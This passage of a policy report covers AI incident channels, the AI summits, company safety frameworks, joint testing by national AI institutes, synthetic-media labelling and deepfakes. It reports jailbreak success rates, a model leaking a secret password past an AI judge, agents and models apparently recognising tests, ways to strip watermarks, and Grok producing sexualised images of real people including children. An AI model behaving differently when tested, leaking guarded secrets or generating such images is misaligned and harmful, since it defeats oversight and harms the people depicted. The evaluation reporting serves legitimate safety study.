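|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI-related incidents, and an AI dialogue in November | Bessent: the US proposal concerns incidents related to national security |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions made with AI |

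None of the written texts is a treaty, so they are better evidence of what was agreed than Bessent's account but have no more legal force. The difference still matters because Bessent's version of Shenzhen would go far beyond the Lima statement. It would cover every drone as well as every nuclear missile, which is hard to reconcile with both countries' interest in autonomous weapons. If the two governments had agreed to that, they would have had strong reasons to write it down. For now, it's safer to assume that they have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons and on setting up a channel.

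### Two Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments signed a short memorandum the following June and opened a direct hotline that August. It carried text by teleprinter, which gave both sides time to translate and think. The memorandum did not define an emergency, because the leaders would recognize one. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were going to help it. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war against Egypt.

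The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, buzzing and sometimes hitting each other for years. The agreement also worked without defining an incident. It listed what crews must not do, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at their bridges, and it required three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met about once a year to review complaints. Their shared profession helped them understand each other, and they could usually keep politicians out of the discussions.

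The US–China channel so far resembles the hotline more than the 1972 agreement, and it lacks the hotline's plain technical arrangements. Neither government seems to have published who answers, how soon, or what each side should report. A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing, even though the two countries' leaders already had a hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though by then their ministries had a hotline too.

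Even without definitions, a channel can carry a warning that a government wants to send, and regular test messages would show that it works. It can't do much about events that a government would rather keep quiet. The cryptography findings relate to AI and national security, and they affect systems in China, but the United States seems very unlikely to volunteer the details to Beijing. They might count as an incident under the broad September wording, but either government can decide that they don't.

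It would be better to copy the 1972 agreement and list specific events. A first list might include an AI agent entering the other country's government or hospital networks, a model running outside its developer's control, and an AI malfunction in military equipment near the other side's forces. Officials could then discuss specific cases each year rather than debate what "incident" means.

### Proving that it was an accident

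Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port, and Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to a data centre in the United States. If an American official calls to say it was an accident, the Chinese side can't easily tell whether that's true, because the official would say the same about a spying operation.

The value of a call to say that an intrusion was accidental depends on how often such claims are true. Suppose that of 100 intrusions from American computers, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate operations. If Washington reports all 20 accidents but also passes off 20 of the operations as accidents, half of its calls are false, and China would be unwise to rely on any one of them. If it lies about only 4 operations, 20 of its 24 calls, or about 83 per cent, are true. Intelligence agencies on one side can therefore ruin the channel for everyone else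 by having too many of their operations passed off as accidents.

A warning is much easier to believe if it arrives before the victim has found anything, because a spy agency has no reason to reveal an operation that the other side hasn't noticed. Logs that Chinese engineers could compare with their own would make it more convincing still. But a government can only send such a warning if the company finds the problem early and reports it to officials at home. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the Medicare breach. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public first. At that speed, most American warnings would come after the victim had discovered the problem, when they are least useful.

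The US–China channel therefore depends on domestic rules about monitoring and reporting. At the Security Council, Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system once smaller agreements and ways to verify them are in place. Such a system would need the same rules and would reach many more countries.

### Countries outside the channel

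Other states benefit from the US–China channel mainly because it can help prevent a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers, which would hurt everyone. Otherwise they gain very little. Australia would not have learned anything sooner from a line between Washington and Beijing. A third country whose hospital network is hit by an American or Chinese agent has no right to be on the call, and the two powers might even prefer to settle the matter between themselves.

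Nuclear accidents offer a better precedent for these countries. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September governments had adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to notify "forthwith", either directly or through the UN's nuclear agency, any country that an accident may affect. Most usefully for AI, the convention covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction as well as at its own facilities, and it applies whether or not anyone meant harm.

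The comparison is imperfect because radiation sets off alarms in neighboring countries, so a government that hides an accident will probably be found out, whereas an AI agent can come and go unnoticed. A warning about an unpatched flaw could also help attackers if it leaked. A duty to report is still justified, but these problems are reasons to keep reports confidential at first and to ask companies for better logs. The harder obstacle is that the United States, where the three cases of 2026 began, opposes new global structures for AI.

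Other governments need not wait for the US–China channel. The EU already collects reports of serious incidents from developers that sell there, and Australia may soon do the same. The two could agree to forward each report to any country whose systems were involved, and let other states join once they have their own reporting laws.

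## The AI summits and the network of national testing institutes

Ten governments already test AI models together, which can reveal a danger before it causes an incident. Their cooperation grew out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. These summits are separate from the REAIM meetings on military AI. The first was about the harm the most capable models might do. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was mostly about spreading AI and paying for it.

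### Four summits

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed the declaration. The governments promised to identify shared risks and build national policies around them, but they set no limits on frontier AI.

The summits came closest to setting limits in Seoul in May 2024. There, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, and to do so before the next summit. Their examples of such abilities included helping someone make a biological weapon and evading human oversight. China attended but did not sign.

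The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which noted the earlier voluntary commitments without adding to them. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. The British government thought the text was unclear on global governance and neglected national security, while Vice President J.D. Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). France left the summit with more than €109 billion in promised investment.

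Both countries signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of testing tools. The US government could sign the declaration because it does not govern AI, even though the US science adviser totally rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit also brought in about $200 billion in investment.

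The new agenda is defensible. India wanted to emphasise development and practical uses, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. But the declaration could have covered access to AI and still included a paragraph on thresholds. The drafters probably gained some signatures by leaving that paragraph out.

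### What the companies promised in Seoul

The promises on dangerous capabilities lasted mainly in company documents. In Seoul, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks, which ones it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. Four more companies signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

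By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

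*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. One criterion was whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Frameworks scored higher for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider").

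The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit.

The researchers chose a demanding standard and judged documents, not conduct, so these scores do not mean that the companies do only a fifth of what they should. The researchers also work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The comparison between companies is more useful. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

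Companies can also easily change their frameworks. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the company's own draft framework. The final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored, so that score may be out of date.

The central promise has the same weakness, since each company decides for itself whether it has reduced a risk "sufficiently". The law has begun to add some force. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria. But a vague framework is hard to break, so fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

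### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct, from October 2023, covers similar topics and asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, including testing models before release, reporting incidents and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers.

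Because the companies all answer the same questions, outsiders can compare them, which is harder with frameworks that each company designs for itself. But answering is voluntary and nobody checks the answers. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments need to coordinate so that minimum standards apply to everyone.

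### Ten institutes and a new name

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 ten of these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

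The network built on a statement about safety science that a smaller group of governments, not including China, had signed in Seoul. China has never joined the network. Members can still download and test the many models that Chinese developers publish. But they have no joint way to examine unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese testers have no say in the methods the network recommends.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes this as a change of priorities. The founding statement had referred to advancing AI safety, whereas the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (DSIT, 2025), emphasised measurement,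 public trust and the adoption of AI.

The network's daily work probably changed less than its new name suggests, because its joint tests had been about methods from the start. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside testers on choosing tests, recording settings and drawing out a model's full capabilities (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

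### One test in ten languages

In early 2025 the network tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran the test on two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

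The full set had 699 prompts, though for some languages the institutes translated only part of it. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model judged every answer, and then people who knew each language reviewed the answers.

On average, the reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and the gap was widest for jailbreaking. In its own test, Japan's institute found that jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Surprisingly, privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

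The AI judge missed many bad answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. Relying on the judge alone would have given a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 20. The judge was particularly poor at spotting answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In a French example, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked this reply as keeping the secret.

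The same test gave different results in different places mainly because the models behaved differently. Real differences in their answers explained more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages. One model gave 62 per cent of its answers to a set of Japanese prompts in English. Translation also affected the results. Canada's institute had to rewrite much of the machine-translated Cantonese because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin.

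Other differences came from reviewers' judgments and national laws. A French reviewer thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English-language reviewer saw no usable instructions in a similar answer. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Testers can agree on translations and software settings, but a single worldwide pass mark would also require them to agree on which country's law to apply and how cautious to be.

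### The harder test of agents

Settings mattered more in the network's next joint test, which evaluated AI agents in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, in the hacking tests, making the models' output more random reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. The second model had extra limits on randomness, which probably explains the difference. Two laboratories testing the same model for the same dangerous ability could therefore reach different conclusions about how dangerous it is if they used different settings.

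In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two agents passed only about 46 and 23 per cent of their tasks on average. These results look much worse than those of the language test, but the testers counted some failures to complete a harmless task as failed tests, so some of the apparently unsafe behaviour was incompetence. A few agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently in real use.

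Members shared the work unequally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were therefore well placed to notice the judges' errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that made them.

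The United States did not take part in the July 2025 test, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the network's published results come from testing a much weaker generation of AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared summary of the science, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and independent experts write it. A panel of advisers, nominated by about 30 governments and several international bodies, comments on drafts. China had an adviser on the panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, which warned that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, making pre-release testing less reliable.

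The report covers only general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, whereas the UN's scientific panel also has to cover AI's benefits. Neither recommends policies, but the report can go into more technical detail on risk and does not depend on a UN vote to continue.

### What the testers can't demand

The network's shared methods are useful to countries with few specialists. Singapore published the prompts from the language test, so a government that wants to check a chatbot in Malay can build on them. The findings also give a Japanese bank, for example, good reason to test a chatbot's safeguards in Japanese before letting it handle customers' accounts.

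However, the warning about the two models in the language test came months after their release. To warn governments earlier, institutes need access to unreleased models, and companies decide whether to give it. The British and American institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, under voluntary agreements. Adan and colleagues point out that testers who depend on a company for access may avoid findings that could lead the company to withdraw it. This supports creating a legal right of access more than it supports distrusting the tests already done.

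Even with access, the network could not stop a release. If all ten institutes found that a model could guide a beginner through making a virus, they could tell the company and warn their governments, but only national or EU law could block the release. The European Commission, whose AI Office represents the EU in the network, can demand access to a general-purpose model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. If the Commission ever did so, a test method that ten governments had agreed on would make its decision easier to defend.

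## Labelling synthetic media across borders

Shared technical methods also matter for labelling synthetic media, which are images, audio or video that people make or alter with AI. A company's label on a video is of little use abroad if other companies' software can't read it. Companies can attach a signed record to a file, hide a signal in the content, or use software that estimates whether AI made the content. The European Union, China and India all require some form of labelling by law, but their rules differ.

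### A signed record

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records the file's origin and edit history. The leading format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

Suppose a news photographer has a camera that supports the format. For each picture, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel is altered. It puts the hash in a record with the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software adds the crop to the record, computes a new hash and signs again. A reader's software can recompute the hash and check the signatures against a list of trusted signers. An AI image generator can also sign a record stating that AI made the picture.

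A valid record proves which key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the picture is true, because a photographer can point the camera at a screen showing a deepfake. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a user got a camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't have one, many platforms discard it when they compress an upload, and a forger can delete it in seconds. Most genuine pictures never had a record, so a missing one is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

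### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that only someone with the right detector can find. In a picture, it may be a pattern of tiny colour changes spread across the whole image so that some of it survives cropping.

Text is harder to watermark because it has less room for a hidden signal. In one method, before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses a secret key to pick half of the vocabulary as "preferred" and nudges the model towards that half. In ordinary text, about 50 per cent of tokens would be preferred. Suppose watermarking raises this to 65 per cent. A 200-token passage would then contain 130 preferred tokens, a count that ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-token passage would contain 13, which ordinary text would reach about 13 per cent of the time. A watermark is therefore strong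 evidence in a long article but very weak evidence in a short post.

If content carries a company's watermark, that company's system probably made or altered it. But a forger can remove a watermark from text by paraphrasing or translating it, and can often weaken one in a picture by having a second AI model redraw the picture. Forgers can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic. Because each company usually has its own detector, someone checking a suspicious video may have to try several.

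### When most alarms are false

Forensic detectors work without cooperation from whoever made the file. Engineers train a program on many real and synthetic examples to recognise the statistical traces that generators leave, then use it to score new files. The score is only an estimate, and it can be wrong because compression can wipe out the traces, newer generators may leave different ones, and a forger with access to the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

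Rare fakes cause the same trouble here as rare attacks do for missile-warning software. Suppose 1 upload in 1,000 is synthetic, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both real and synthetic files. Of 100,000 uploads, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 real files, or 4,995. The share of flagged files that are synthetic is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 per cent.

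If 1 in 1,000 uploads were synthetic, a platform that labelled every flagged file as AI would mislabel more than 50 genuine files for each fake it caught. Synthetic uploads are probably much more common than that on many platforms now, but even at 1 in 10, almost a third of the labels would be wrong. The same detector is far more useful to a fact-checker. If half of the videos that readers send in are synthetic, 95 per cent of the videos it flags will be synthetic.

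### Models that anyone can download

All the marking methods depend on whoever runs the AI system. A company that runs a video generator on its own servers can sign and watermark every file before the user sees it. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to run, the user controls each step. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, added the watermark in a separate step after generating the image, and users could switch it off by deleting a line of code. A watermark built into the model itself is harder to remove, but users can weaken it by training the model further, or choose another model that never had one.

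Marking is in practice voluntary for anyone willing to run a model at home, and the EU's rules partly reflect this. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask companies to forbid users to remove metadata (information stored in a file alongside its content), but developers of open-source models need only say in the documentation that users should leave it in place. A signature is also less reliable on a home computer, where the user may be able to extract the secret key.

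### Labelling laws in the EU, China and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose it with a label that people can see or hear without special tools. The duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

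The code of practice that Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted is a voluntary way to comply with the law, and is separate from the code for general-purpose models. Because no single technique is good enough, signatories must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark, and offer a free detector for their own marks. Forensic detectors are optional because the experts did not think them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

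The AI Act has two large gaps. It does not cover a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media, unless the person regularly earns money that way. It also does not require platforms that merely host content to label it. The Commission's guidelines only "strongly encourage" these platforms to preserve labels, as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains.

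China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label as well as hidden metadata, and the visible label must also appear on files that users download, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and add their own notice, and users must declare synthetic content they post. App stores must check that AI services label their output. A mandatory national standard sets the format, which makes the Chinese system more uniform than the European one.

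China's labelling rules are designed to limit companies' costs. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official at the Chinese internet regulator explained that the hidden label names only the latest platform that spread the file, and that platforms do not have to run forensic detectors. The designers relied mainly on metadata because watermarking would have been too expensive for many companies. A forger can therefore remove the hidden label easily, although the rules forbid it.

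India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Services that create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

| | European Union | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Professional users, on deepfakes | AI services and platforms | AI services and platforms |
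| Hidden mark | Required; the code asks for signed metadata and a watermark | Metadata required, watermark optional | Metadata or similar, where feasible |
| Duty on platforms | None under the AI Act, only encouragement | Check metadata and add a notice | Large platforms ask uploaders, check and label |
| Private uploader | Exempt | Must declare | Must declare on large platforms |
| In force from | 2 August 2026 (hidden marks on older systems, 2 December 2026) | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

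### One video, three jurisdictions

Suppose a freelancer in Shenzhen uses a Chinese app to generate a realistic clip of a bridge collapsing in Mumbai. The app must put a visible label on the exported file and add hidden metadata that identifies the provider. The freelancer can ask for a copy without the visible label, an exception noted in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*, but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep a log of the request. EU law would also apply to the app if its provider expected people in Europe to use the output. The law probably would not apply if the clip reached Europe by a route the provider could not foresee.

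A production company in Berlin buys the clip and uses an AI tool to add a crowd and sirens. The company must now visibly label the clip as a deepfake. If the tool's provider has signed the EU code, the tool adds a signed record and a watermark. The tool should also keep the Chinese metadata, but only as far as this is technically feasible and the tool can recognise the metadata under open standards. If the company had only shortened the clip in an ordinary editing program, the code would not have required that program to keep the metadata.

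Someone in Mumbai then downloads the clip and posts it on a large social media platform. The uploader must declare it synthetic, and the platform must check and label it. But the platform compresses the file, which often destroys both the Chinese metadata and the signed European record. The visible labels survive unless the uploader has cropped them out. The watermark is the hidden mark most likely to survive, but the platform can detect it only if it knows which company's detector to use.

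All three sets of rules required visible labels on the clip, and it should also have carried at least three hidden marks. If the uploader lies, however, only a single watermark may remain. The EU code tries to fix this last problem by February 2027. Signatories can place a public "signpost" in each file that identifies which detector to use, build a shared detector, or adopt a common method for querying one another's detectors. An Indian platform could also use these tools, although European law would not require it to.

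### What viewers actually see

Independent tests suggest that labels often fail to reach viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post tested eight large platforms by uploading an AI-generated video with C2PA provenance data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this. That month the publication Indicator reported an audit of 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which found that the platforms had correctly labelled about 30 per cent.

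The Washington Post tested only one video, so its result cannot give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a platform can fail to use the data even when it is present. Indicator's sample is large enough to show a general problem. Part of the problem starts with the image generators, before any platform is involved. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38 per cent marked their images adequately for machines to read.

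The tests predate the EU's duties, and AI companies have probably improved their marking since then. Platforms in Europe are less likely to have started showing the marks, since the AI Act does not require them to. A 2025 California law does require large platforms to show viewers provenance data, starting in January 2027. China's platforms have had such a duty for more than a year. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the first to act, but does not report how many posts they miss.

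### Who writes the common format

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires ways to identify AI-generated content but sets no format, so that work falls to standards bodies. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, started a collaboration on authenticity standards with the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. C2PA takes part, as do a Chinese government research academy and the human rights group Witness. The collaboration is therefore one of the few places where people working on the American-led and Chinese formats regularly meet.

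The collaboration has mainly produced surveys. ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* sorts existing standards into five groups: provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. The paper helps regulators choose among dozens of specifications and points out gaps. But the collaboration's stated objectives are to provide a forum and map standards, which doesn't oblige Chinese platforms to read C2PA records.

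C2PA has published its specification and keeps updating it, and ISO and IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, a related standard for images, in January 2025. Standards for watermarks are well behind. When the EU code came out in June 2026, its drafters found that only signed metadata had standards for working across companies' systems. The industry is partly filling the gap through private deals. According to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google has been working with other AI companies, including Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI, to promote trust across platforms.

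Labelling should be one of the easier subjects to agree on, because a shared file format does not require any country to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The difficulty is agreeing on who decides which signatures to trust. A company or government that controls the list of trusted signers can make a foreign newspaper's pictures look unverified. China is unlikely to let a coalition led by American companies keep that list for Chinese platforms, and few Western newsrooms would accept one kept in Beijing. The two sides could avoid most of this dispute with a more modest agreement that each side's software will preserve the other's metadata and be able to read its basic "made by AI" field.

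### A false admission in wartime

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days. During the fighting, someone altered footage of an old press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that the deepfake had drawn nearly 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets treated the admission as real. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos it had identified had more than 100 million views in total.

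The danger of such videos on X is indirect, since neither government needed them to count aircraft and commanders have better sources. A false admission of weakness can create public pressure to continue an attack, and a false announcement of troop movements could alarm an opponent before anyone has checked it. Crisis hotlines let governments ask each other directly, but they don't help the public or the press.

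A labelling law would probably not have stopped the Chaudhry video, since its maker wanted people to believe it was real. Signed official statements might have helped. If Pakistan's armed forces had digitally signed the recording of every press conference, an editor could have checked within a minute whether the clip was one of theirs. An editor in India would still have had to decide whether to trust a denial from the enemy, but would have known that the clip did not come from an official source.

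Elections give officials more time to prepare. Ahead of the 2026 votes in Scotland and Wales, officials tested procedures for spotting suspected deepfakes and quickly warning candidates, police and the public. Brazil's highest electoral court has set binding rules on synthetic depictions of political figures. In the American midterm campaign, by contrast, political organisations released realistic videos of candidates saying things they had never said, some with easily missed disclosures. These examples come from the World Economic Forum's *Why synthetic media is a new kind of cybersecurity threat* (2026). Its author, Ben Colman, runs a company that sells deepfake detection, so his call for real-time detection everywhere deserves more caution than his examples.

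### Dismissing true recordings

Deepfakes also give people an excuse to deny real evidence, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although the White House press office had already indicated that it was real and showed a contractor at work. He added that he might have to blame AI if something really bad happened. A general filmed ordering an attack on civilians could also claim that the video was AI-generated.

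Public warnings about deepfakes may make this worse. Colman cites a 2026 audio study in which participants grew more distrustful of genuine speech without getting noticeably better at recognising synthetic speech. If that finding holds more widely, campaigns that simply tell people to be suspicious reduce belief in true recordings as well as false ones.

Labels on synthetic content cannot disprove a claim that a genuine recording is fake. That requires evidence that the recording is genuine, such as a signed record from the camera, a second video from another angle, or testimony from people who were there.

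### Whether labels catch only the honest

A propagandist can evade labelling by using an open-weight model, deleting the metadata and lying to the platform. Critics therefore say that labelling burdens honest users and misses the people it most needs to catch. An imperfect system may even help propagandists if viewers come to assume that anything without a label is real.

When platforms label only some synthetic posts, viewers have little reason to assume that an unlabelled post is authentic. Suppose 10 posts in 100 are synthetic and platforms label 30 per cent of them, as in Indicator's audit. Of the 97 posts without a label, 7 are still synthetic. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a post is synthetic only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, and platforms should tell users this plainly.

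Many misleading videos start as jokes, advertisements or attempts to attract followers, which people make with popular apps and someone else later reposts as news. The makers seldom remove watermarks, so a label that survives reposting would prevent much of the confusion. Requiring labels also slows forgers down somewhat by forcing them to use less convenient tools. Labels are worth requiring for these reasons, as long as governments do not treat them as a defence against hostile states.

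### Witnesses who cannot sign

A person who films soldiers shooting at a crowd may be in danger if the file reveals their identity. C2PA does not require a name, and a user can leave out the location. But a signature may still be traceable to a device, and a poorly designed app may record more than its user realises. The Chinese system carries a greater risk, because platforms there know their users' real identities and providers log each request for an unlabelled file. A government can use these records to trace satirists as well as the makers of deepfakes.

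Labels can also cause problems for witnesses who use AI to protect other people. Suppose the person in the crowd uses an AI tool to blur the protesters' faces before posting the video. A label that reads only "altered by AI" would give the army an easy excuse to dismiss the video. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to record which operation the AI performed, but leave this optional. That detail matters a great deal to a witness, because a label reading "faces blurred" would disclose the edit without casting doubt on the shooting.

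As signed records become more common, unsigned videos will look more suspicious. Newsrooms and courts should therefore treat a signature as one piece of evidence and never require one before considering a video. Investigators can still compare an unsigned video with satellite images, weather records and other people's footage. That takes hours or days, which is usually acceptable for a war crimes case but too slow for checking a rumour during a battle.

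## Sexual deepfakes and voice-clone fraud: cooperation between police and courts

Labeling sexual deepfakes as AI-generated does little for the victims, because the picture humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows that AI made it. The victim needs someone to take the picture down, find whoever made it and stop the tool from making more. A company tricked by a cloned voice into paying a fraudster needs its money back. In both cases the victim, the offender and the evidence are often in different countries.

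### Eleven days of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also works inside X, his social media platform. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photos with a short written request. Many people asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in all. An estimated 23,000 showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson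 (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated at least 1.8 million public images of women alone.

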